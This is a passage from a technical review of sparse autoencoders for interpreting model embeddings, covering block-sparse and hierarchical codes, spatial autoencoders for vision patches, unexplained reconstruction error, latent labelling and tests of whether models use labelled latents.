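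Working out afterwards which latents belong together is difficult. The paper compared five ways to match them, using the three main latents for each of three features. Cosine similarity between atoms, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not separate the features. Measures based on which latents are active together worked better, but the test covered only nine latents.

### Seven spokes

The weekday circle may be a weaker example than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between two days are meaningful in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the embedding around the circle in equal steps at layer 2, the model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the circle held seven separate states. Earlier work had found smooth changes, but Gupta and colleagues argue that these appear only when the intervention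 is close to the output.

They also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days. They tried time of day because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday. Time of day did cause a shift, but of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

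When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the embeddings moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the two days, so these prompts didn't fill the gaps between days either.

If there are only seven states, one for each day, then using seven latents loses little by ignoring the points in between. The latents still don't show the calendar order, which is visible in the plane. However, days are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether continuous properties such as colour behave differently.

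### Counting groups instead of directions

Block-sparse codes replace the single atom with a group of b atoms that span a small subspace. If Dg is the matrix of atoms in group g and zg is its list of b coefficients, then

v ≈ D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + DGzG, with at most k of the lists non-zero.

An ordinary sparse code is the case b = 1. The bound now limits the number of active groups, and each active group counts once, however many of its dimensions it uses. An encoder computes every zg and keeps the k groups with the longest zg.

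The support takes far fewer bits to describe when atoms are grouped. Choosing 32 of 4,096 separate atoms takes about 266 bits. If the same atoms form 1,024 groups of four, choosing 8 groups takes about 65.

In a block code, the length of zg gives the strength of the feature, and the position of Dgzg within the subspace gives its value, such as which colour or angle. The individual atoms in a group have no meaning of their own, because rotating them together with their coefficients changes neither the reconstruction nor the length of zg (*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, 2026).

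Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, trained three kinds of block-sparse autoencoder. On artificial sums of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, the best-matching group reproduced 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. This comparison favours blocks, since a single atom can't reproduce a circle however well the autoencoder works.

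On real embeddings from the vision model DINOv3, groups of two to four atoms gave a shorter description than single atoms at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. Even groups that could use 16 dimensions used about three on average.

They also studied InceptionV1, an older image model in which different neurons respond to curves at different angles. In an autoencoder, different latents also respond to different angles. One block, however, was active for curves at every angle, and its position moved around a loop as the angle changed. Angle is continuous, so this is a better example of a multi-dimensional feature than the days of the week.

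Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran a fairer artificial test by also grouping an ordinary autoencoder's latents after training. They used 64 lines and 64 curved shapes in 128 dimensions, with four active at a time:

| Method | Variance recovered, independent features | Variance recovered, correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
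| Ordinary autoencoder, best grouping | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse autoencoder | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Blocks still did better, but some shapes were split across two blocks. Both blocks began learning the same shape at about the same time, then diverged until they represented nearly perpendicular parts of it. Preventing overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90.

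Group size can also reintroduce polysemanticity. With three dimensions per group, up to three unrelated lines ended up in one group. Mixing groups of different sizes did not work with any of the selection rules tested. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead penalises each group for using more dimensions than it needs, and proves that, under its model's assumptions, the best solution recovers a feature's subspace.

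### Features in a hierarchy

The linear representation hypothesis usually requires all atoms to be nearly perpendicular, but training doesn't ensure this. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) fine-tuned autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B in *Superposition Without Interference?*, and the atoms overlapped most in the autoencoder that had no penalty on overlap. Requiring atoms to be nearly perpendicular may also be wrong for features in a hierarchy.

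*From Flat to Hierarchical* proposes a different one, called conditional orthogonality. Features on different levels, such as "pet" and "cat", have perpendicular directions, but features on the same level, such as "cat" and "dog", can overlap. Take these three atoms:

pet = (1, 0, 0), cat = (0, 1, 0), dog = (0, 0.8, 0.6).

A text about a cat might have the embedding (2, 1, 0), which is 2 times the "pet" atom plus 1 times the "cat" atom. An encoder whose weights equal the atoms gives 2 for "pet", 1 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog", so "dog" scores nearly as high as "cat" although the text doesn't mention a dog. Different weights would fix this example, but not the problem in general once there are more atoms than dimensions.

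The paper's autoencoder, MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit as its encoder. It selects "pet" and subtracts it, which leaves (0, 1, 0). It then selects "cat" and subtracts that. Nothing remains, so "dog" gets a coefficient of zero. Each choice depends on the atoms already selected, so the code is a nonlinear function of the embedding. Training adjusts the atoms to fit codes of this kind.

One test of this used 20 artificial features, with 11 parents and nine children split evenly among three of the parents. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders preserved the overlap between siblings but absorbed parents into children. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept the parent and child levels separate but gave siblings negative similarities that the true features did not have. MP-SAE recovered both the sibling overlap and the separation between levels when siblings overlapped moderately, but did worse on both when they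 overlapped strongly.

On four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, MP-SAE reconstructed embeddings more accurately than the others at the same L0. Its atoms overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but the ones it selected for any single input overlapped less. In CLIP, ordinary autoencoders mostly learned separate latents for images and captions, while many MP-SAE latents responded to both. This is likely because the first few atoms account for the difference between images and text, leaving the content they share.

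The larger artificial test in *SynthSAEBench* was less encouraging because autoencoders of this kind also seemed to exploit accidental overlaps between features. The evidence that MP-SAE recovers true hierarchies comes mainly from the test with 20 features. MP-SAE is presented as a tool for studying such structure rather than as a better autoencoder overall.

### Neighbouring patches

Vision models split an image into patches and compute an embedding for each. An ordinary autoencoder codes every patch separately, and its training loss is a sum over patches. Shuffling the patches of an image leaves the loss unchanged. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* argues that this amounts to assuming that neighbouring patches choose their features independently. (The assumption concerns patches, not different features within one patch.)

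Images violate this assumption, because grass or a ceiling usually covers many adjacent patches. DINOv2 embeddings violate it too, since a patch's neighbours predict its embedding better than the same number of random patches from the same image. As a result, ordinary autoencoders produce fragmented codes. For example, a latent for "grass" can be inactive on some patches in the middle of a lawn, where other latents activate instead.

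The paper's alternative, Spatial-SAE, writes the code of patch i as sᵢ + rᵢ. The smooth part sᵢ comes only from the neighbouring patches, and the local part rᵢ describes what they can't predict, such as an edge or a small object. For each pair of neighbours, training adds a penalty proportional to

‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² − ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²,

so smooth parts should agree and local parts should differ. A further penalty on the size of the local parts prevents them from growing without limit.

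On artificial images with known features, Spatial-SAE's atoms matched the true ones better in 96% of comparisons across four kinds of autoencoder. The images were designed with smooth and local parts, which favours the method, though they were not generated from its exact assumptions. On DINOv2 with TopK, the F1 of the best latent for each labelled class rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of a linear probe's. Codes also became more consistent within labelled regions, but a penalty on differences between neighbours would probably cause that by itself.

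This approach is less accurate than an ordinary autoencoder, which explained more of the variance by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that change fastest. The researchers argue that concepts rarely depend on such fine detail. That seems right for lawns and ceilings, but less so for small objects and thin edges. Anyone who studies small objects or thin edges should check that the local part captures them.

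### What the code leaves out

Even good autoencoders don't reconstruct embeddings perfectly. The TopK autoencoders compared earlier for Gemma 2 2B left 7% to 17% of the variance unexplained. This error would matter little for interpretation if it were random noise.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) showed that much of the error sparse autoencoders leave is predictable. For public autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted linear regressions from each embedding v to its error v − v̂. These explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. Regressions for the error's squared length did even better in most layers. Larger autoencoders had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

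The predictable part of the error may come from missing atoms. If no atom covers some subspace, the error contains the embedding's projection onto that subspace, which is a linear function of the embedding. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this explanation. Autoencoders trained only on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than general ones did, and linear regression could predict less of that error. Their dictionaries had fewer topics to cover, so they seem to have had room for more of the relevant features.

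The part of the autoencoder's error that linear regression can't predict seems to be different from the part it can. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part, reconstruction was worse and the latents were less interpretable for the unpredictable part. Putting that part back still improves the model's predictions, in proportion to its size. A better solver for the codes barely reduced it, so the one-pass encoder is not the main cause. Using the codes from earlier layers reduced it more.

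Nobody knows what this part consists of. *From Flat to Hierarchical* suggests that it consists of features a linear encoder can't detect, and offers MP-SAE's better reconstructions as indirect evidence. Curved features are another possible explanation, since covering a circle with single atoms leaves an error that is a nonlinear function of the angle.

### Larger dictionaries and a better k

Some of these failures may come from badly chosen settings rather than a wrong model. The case for this is strongest for hierarchies, where a larger dictionary or a higher k brought back missing parent latents.

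It is much weaker for dense latents, because a larger dictionary can't make a common feature rare. Sun and colleagues found that longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. They also found that changing L0 or the dictionary size neither removed the latents aligned with the main principal component nor added many more.

A larger dictionary can represent curved features less well, because it can cut them into thinner slices. In an artificial test with 48 shapes and 512 atoms, a small group of atoms captured each shape best when k was near 4, while shapes shattered at lower k and were diluted at higher k. The autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B used k between 64 and 256, but no one knows whether any single k would capture all of a language model's curved features at once. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that block-sparse codes also split shapes, even with half or twice as many groups,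 and that raising k from 4 to 8 split every shape.

No setting can fix the assumption about neighbouring patches, because shuffling them leaves the loss unchanged for every m and k.

The unexplained error can be split in a similar way, into a predictable and an unpredictable part. The predictable part shrinks as dictionaries grow, which is consistent with smaller dictionaries missing atoms. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across dictionary sizes at a fixed L0, but fell when L0 rose. If that trend continues, a larger dictionary alone will never give a complete reconstruction, and a larger k will improve the reconstruction only by making the codes less sparse.

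## Reading an embedding from its sparse code

To interpret a sparse code, someone has to work out what each of its latents responds to and check the answer. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the inputs that activate each latent most strongly, plus a random sample from the rest of its range.
2. Propose a label that fits both groups.
3. Test the label on new inputs by predicting which of them activate the latent.
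4. List the latents that are active for the embedding of interest, with their labels and coefficients.
5. Report how much of the embedding the list leaves out.

### Writing and testing labels

The sample in step 1 matters because weak activations are often less specific than strong ones. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well texts matched the labels of four latents, using about 1,000 activations for each. The strongest activations of their "Golden Gate Bridge" latent were nearly all references to the bridge, but weaker ones also came from similar bridges and tourist attractions. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would choose too narrow a label.

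Dictionaries are usually too large for people to label by hand, so language models write most labels. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) used GPT5-mini to label 36,864 latents of SmolLM2, a small language model, using the 16 contexts that activated each one most strongly. Some labels are clear, such as one for keyboard keys and shortcuts. Another covers file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". A label like that can fit all 16 contexts without helping to predict what else will activate the latent.

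An intruder test checks whether a latent has a theme. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) gave a language model the nine passages that most activated a latent and one random passage that didn't. The language model found the intruder 86% of the time for an autoencoder with k = 32 and 76% of the time with k = 128, compared with 10% for guessing.

To test a label, *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model the label and a mix of texts, half of which activated the latent, and asked it which texts activated the latent. It ran the same test on an untrained autoencoder as a control, which was needed because random dictionaries can also get good interpretability scores. The trained autoencoders generally scored higher.

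A good score on a balanced test can still be misleading for a rare latent. Suppose a label fits 90% of the texts that activate a latent and 10% of the texts that don't. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 90%, but if the latent is active on only one text in 100, only about 8% of the texts that fit the label will activate it.

### A passage about the 1960s

Park and colleagues also published a reading of a single embedding. They studied SimLM, a model that turns search queries and passages into embeddings, and trained a BatchTopK autoencoder on 8.8 million passages and half a million queries. Their example is a passage titled "1960s Important News and Events, Key Technology Fashion and Popular Culture". It gives average incomes and house prices for 1960 and 1969, and converts $100 in 1960 to $679.09 in 2005. These were its five strongest latents:

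| Latent | Label | Weighted value | Matching part of the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8983 | Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960 | 5.80 | incomes and house prices |
| 21047 | Contexts of income-related financial and economic | 1.62 | average income |
| 20216 | 1960s-70s cultural and fashion evolution | 1.58 | the title |
| 1119 | Economic inflation definition and causes | 1.44 | the value of $100 in 2005 |
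| 24152 | Salary trend reports with comparative yearly analysis | 1.35 | income in 1960 and 1969 |

The embedding therefore seems to represent a text about money in the 1960s, with some popular culture. The labels are approximate. For example, latent 1119 fits the conversion of $100, but converting a sum doesn't define inflation or explain its causes.

To get these values, Park and colleagues multiplied each coefficient by a weight that is larger for rarer latents, because the most common latents tend to be vague. A latent active on one passage in 1,000 gets three times the weight of one active on one passage in ten. This weighting makes the list more informative, but the list's order may differ from the order of the raw coefficients.

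The list also leaves out most of the code, since with k = 32 a typical passage has about 27 other active latents. Even the whole code leaves 19% of the variance unexplained on average, so a complete reading would also give the error for this particular passage.

Older readings also had large unnamed parts. *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits the word vector for "apple" into technology, fruit, dessert and organism. In the version that Yun and colleagues print, technology has a weight of 0.22 and fruit 0.16, while "other" has 0.42.

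The part of SimLM's embeddings that the sparse codes leave unexplained affects its search results. Park and colleagues measured search quality with MRR@10, which is higher when the first correct passage is nearer the top of the first ten results. MRR@10 fell from 0.411 with the original embeddings to 0.328 with embeddings rebuilt from sparse codes at k = 32, and to 0.371 at k = 128.

They also tested whether people could use the labels. Given a passage's labels and values, people picked the right passage from ten options 94% of the time. The nine alternatives were random, so knowing the general topic was probably enough in most cases. In a harder test, people saw the labels for a query and two passages and predicted which passage SimLM would rank higher. They were right 90% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

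### Satellite images

Benson and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to two public sets of satellite embeddings, AlphaEarth (64 numbers per vector) and Tessera (128), which have one vector for every 10-metre pixel of land. The dictionaries had 512 to 2,048 atoms. With 1,024 atoms and k = 16, the codes left 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained and 8.4% of Tessera's. With frozen random atoms, the figures were 22% and 47%, so learning the atoms improved reconstruction. However, 16 coefficients is a quarter of AlphaEarth's original 64 numbers, so its codes aren't very sparse.

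Pixels have no accompanying text, so the researchers compared latents with published maps. They grouped the maps' classes into 20 concepts, such as water and cropland. They counted a latent as aligned with a concept if its activity distinguished pixels of at least one class in that group from other pixels with an AUROC of at least 0.65.

A typical coordinate of the original AlphaEarth embedding was aligned with 12 of the 20 concepts, while 88% of the latents in a Matryoshka autoencoder were aligned with at most one. This is weaker evidence that latents have single meanings than it seems, because 80% of the latents were aligned with no concept. The figure for the autoencoder with frozen random atoms was similar, at 89%.

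Sparsity alone can produce this result. If a latent is active on a share p of a class's pixels and nowhere else, its AUROC is (1 + p)/2, so reaching 0.65 requires p = 0.3. The average latent is active on only 1.6% of pixels, which means few latents can align with even one broad class.

The researchers also looked for latents that divide a broad class into meaningful types. They picked three that respond to trees and shrubs and examined the 2,000 image patches that activated each one most strongly. For one latent, 80% of the patches were in tropical rainforest climates. For another, 91% were in subarctic and continental climates. But random compact regions of forest matched the climate maps about as well, so the latents may distinguish regions of the world rather than types of vegetation.

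Sparse codes might also help identify predictions that are unreliable because a pixel is unlike the training data. For tree height, distances between AlphaEarth codes ranked prediction errors better than distances between the original embeddings in 77 of 88 tests. But codes from an untrained random dictionary gave the same improvement, and sparse codes didn't help with elevation predictions. Benson and colleagues conclude that neither application is reliable enough for practical use.

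### What remains after averaging

Many sentence embeddings are averages of token vectors. If each token vector has a sparse code over the same atoms, the sentence's code is the average of the token codes, because decoding is linear. The averaged code is usually much less sparse than the token codes. With five active atoms per token, a ten-token sentence can use up to 50 atoms.

Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, measure how much each atom contributes to the sentence vector s. If z̄ⱼ is the average coefficient of atom aⱼ, its contribution is

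z̄ⱼ · ⟨aⱼ, s⟩.

If the code reconstructs s exactly, the contributions add up to ‖s‖², so dividing each one by ‖s‖² gives its share of the total. A contribution can be negative when atoms overlap and partly cancel.

Averaging favours atoms that are active on many tokens. If the atoms are perpendicular, an atom's contribution is the square of its average coefficient. In a text of ten tokens, an atom with coefficient 1 on every token contributes 1, while an atom with coefficient 1 on a single token contributes 0.01. To contribute as much, the second atom would need a coefficient of 10 on that token.

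A test of this used 20,000 English sentences and all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence-embedding model, with 64 atoms and five per token. One atom responded mainly to adjectives that modify nouns, such as "technical" and "major", and another to surnames such as "Wheeler" and "Fuller". Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most to the sentence embeddings, and punctuation contributed little. Among grammatical roles, subjects, objects and sentence roots (usually main verbs) contributed most.

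Training also rewarded the codes for predicting parts of speech and grammatical roles, so the match between atoms and grammar is partly a result of that training. Nouns are common, which raises their total, although punctuation is also common and contributed little. This model's embeddings have 384 dimensions, so 64 atoms can account for only part of each embedding.

### Searching with sparse codes

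Sparse codes can also replace embeddings in a search system. Comparing two codes takes little computation because only latents active in both add to the score. *Beyond Matryoshka* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 4 to 16 active latents can preserve the performance of a dense embedding of 2,048 numbers. Its main tests used ImageNet, where the task is to identify one of 1,000 classes. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to choose 4 latents from 8,192, so even very short codes can represent far more than 1,000 classes.

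Search needs finer distinctions. Wen and colleagues trained codes with 32 active latents on embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Their method, CSR, adds a training term that pushes the codes of different inputs apart. These are the averages over three text datasets per task, with higher scores better:

| Task | Full embedding | CSR | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 88.5 | 86.5 | 83.6 |
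| Clustering | 56.0 | 55.2 | 52.8 |
| Search | 61.5 | 55.6 | 50.1 |

CSR kept about 98% of the full embedding's score for classification but only 90% for search, while making comparisons about 38 times faster. Good search results show that the codes keep useful information, but not that the latents have clear meanings.

Park and colleagues used labelled latents instead of words as index terms. With up to 24 latents per passage, MRR@10 was 0.343, compared with 0.183 for BM25, a standard method based on matching words. The latents also helped when a query and a passage used different words. For example, latents for uterine anatomy and pregnancy matched a query about the "womb" to a passage about the "uterus".

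The labels show which latents produced a match, and they can also reveal when a latent mixes more than one concept. For the query "when does the fall start", one matching latent was labeled "Seasonal identity and feminine name trends". It may combine the seasons with names such as Summer and Autumn.

### Latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet is the best-known example for the hidden layers of large language models. Templeton and colleagues labelled latents and then set some of them to extreme values to see whether the model's output changed in line with the labels. When they set the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent to ten times its maximum, the model started to describe itself as the bridge.

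Another latent was active on misspelt variable names in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. The researchers labelled it "code error". When they set it to three times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they set it to minus five times the maximum, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

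Templeton and colleagues called such results compelling evidence that their labels matched how the model uses the latents. But the changes were far outside the latents' normal range, so they may have triggered computations that the latents don't normally affect.

A label based on the inputs that activate a latent can also be a poor description of the latent's effects. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that activated most strongly on disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers 87.5% of the time when asked about its identity. Adding a large amount of the latent's direction reduced this to zero. With half that amount, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of its answers were fully coherent.

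### Three claims that a reading can make

An interpretation can claim that a latent tracks a concept, that an embedding contains the concept, or that the model uses it. The inflation latent from the 1960s passage illustrates the difference:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The latent tracks the concept | Latent 1119 is active on passages about inflation | The label predicts activity on new inputs better than labels from an untrained autoencoder do |
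| The embedding contains the concept | One can tell from the embedding that the passage concerns inflation | A classifier detects the concept in new embeddings, but not after training on shuffled labels |
| The model uses the concept | SimLM ranks the passage higher for queries about inflation because of it | Changing the concept's representation by a normal amount changes the output as predicted |

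An active latent is weak evidence for the second claim because it may be responding to an overlapping direction. An inactive latent doesn't show that the concept is absent, since another latent may have absorbed it. Tehenan and colleagues ran a suitable test by training linear classifiers on token vectors. These identified the part of speech with up to 89% accuracy, while classifiers trained on shuffled inputs stayed near chance.

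Even reliable detection doesn't show that a model uses the information. For search embeddings, use is fairly easy to test because the ranking depends only on the cosine similarity between query and passage. Cai and colleagues found latents active for both and removed their directions from the passage's embedding. The similarity fell on all seven datasets. It rose when they kept only those directions. Latents active only for the passage had the opposite effect.

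Some of this follows from the geometry, because a latent active for both texts usually marks a direction they share. The comparison between dictionaries is more informative. With the same number of latents, the directions in Cai and colleagues' dictionary affected the similarity more than those in an ordinary autoencoder's.

### Testing latents within their normal range

Testing whether the model uses a latent is harder in a hidden layer, because many later computations can affect the output. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested two published latents in Gemma 2 2B. One is active for people, places and works the model has information about, and the other is active for those it doesn't. The second seemed to explain why the model sometimes declines to answer.

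The usual evidence supported the latent's "unknown" label. The latent distinguished unknown names from known ones with an AUROC of 0.745, and adding a large amount of its direction raised the share of questions the model declined from 33% to 79%. But when Che and Li set the latent to a high value within its normal range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2).

They then paired questions about known and unknown names. The model declined the unknown ones 27.7 points more often. To measure how much of this difference the latent could produce, they copied its value from the question about an unknown name into the question about a known one:

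installed share = (change after copying the value) / (natural difference).

The result was 0.12, or about 3.4 points. Copying the value the other way removed 0.07 of the difference. Both intervals include zero, and with 148 pairs the test could easily miss a small effect.

The test of the "known" latent is clearer. Asking about something by its common name instead of a rare alias raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 points and also raised this latent's activation. When Che and Li copied the whole hidden-layer vector from the common-name question into the rare-name question, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. Copying only the latent changed accuracy by −0.2 points. So the vector contained the information that improved the answers, but this latent didn't carry it.

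The same kind of test can give a positive result. Che and Li tested 147 published latents in Pythia-70M for subject-verb agreement, such as "the nurse is" and "the nurses are", using nouns that weren't used to choose the latents. Copying the latents' values produced 95% of the natural difference in the model's preference between the two verb forms, and copying them the other way removed 95% of it. They also changed an earlier layer and then restored only these latents, which reversed 88% of the effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the set as a whole, but it doesn't show that each latent has a separate role.

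The results also depend on how one writes the values into the model. Che and Li first added multiples of the atoms. A second method matched the requested latent values more closely, but the installed share fell from 95% to 80%, probably because later layers take the hidden-layer vector as input, not the autoencoder's code.

If removing a single latent has little effect, the model may still use it, because other latents may carry the same information. In Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three latents related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the hidden-layer vectors by the same amount.
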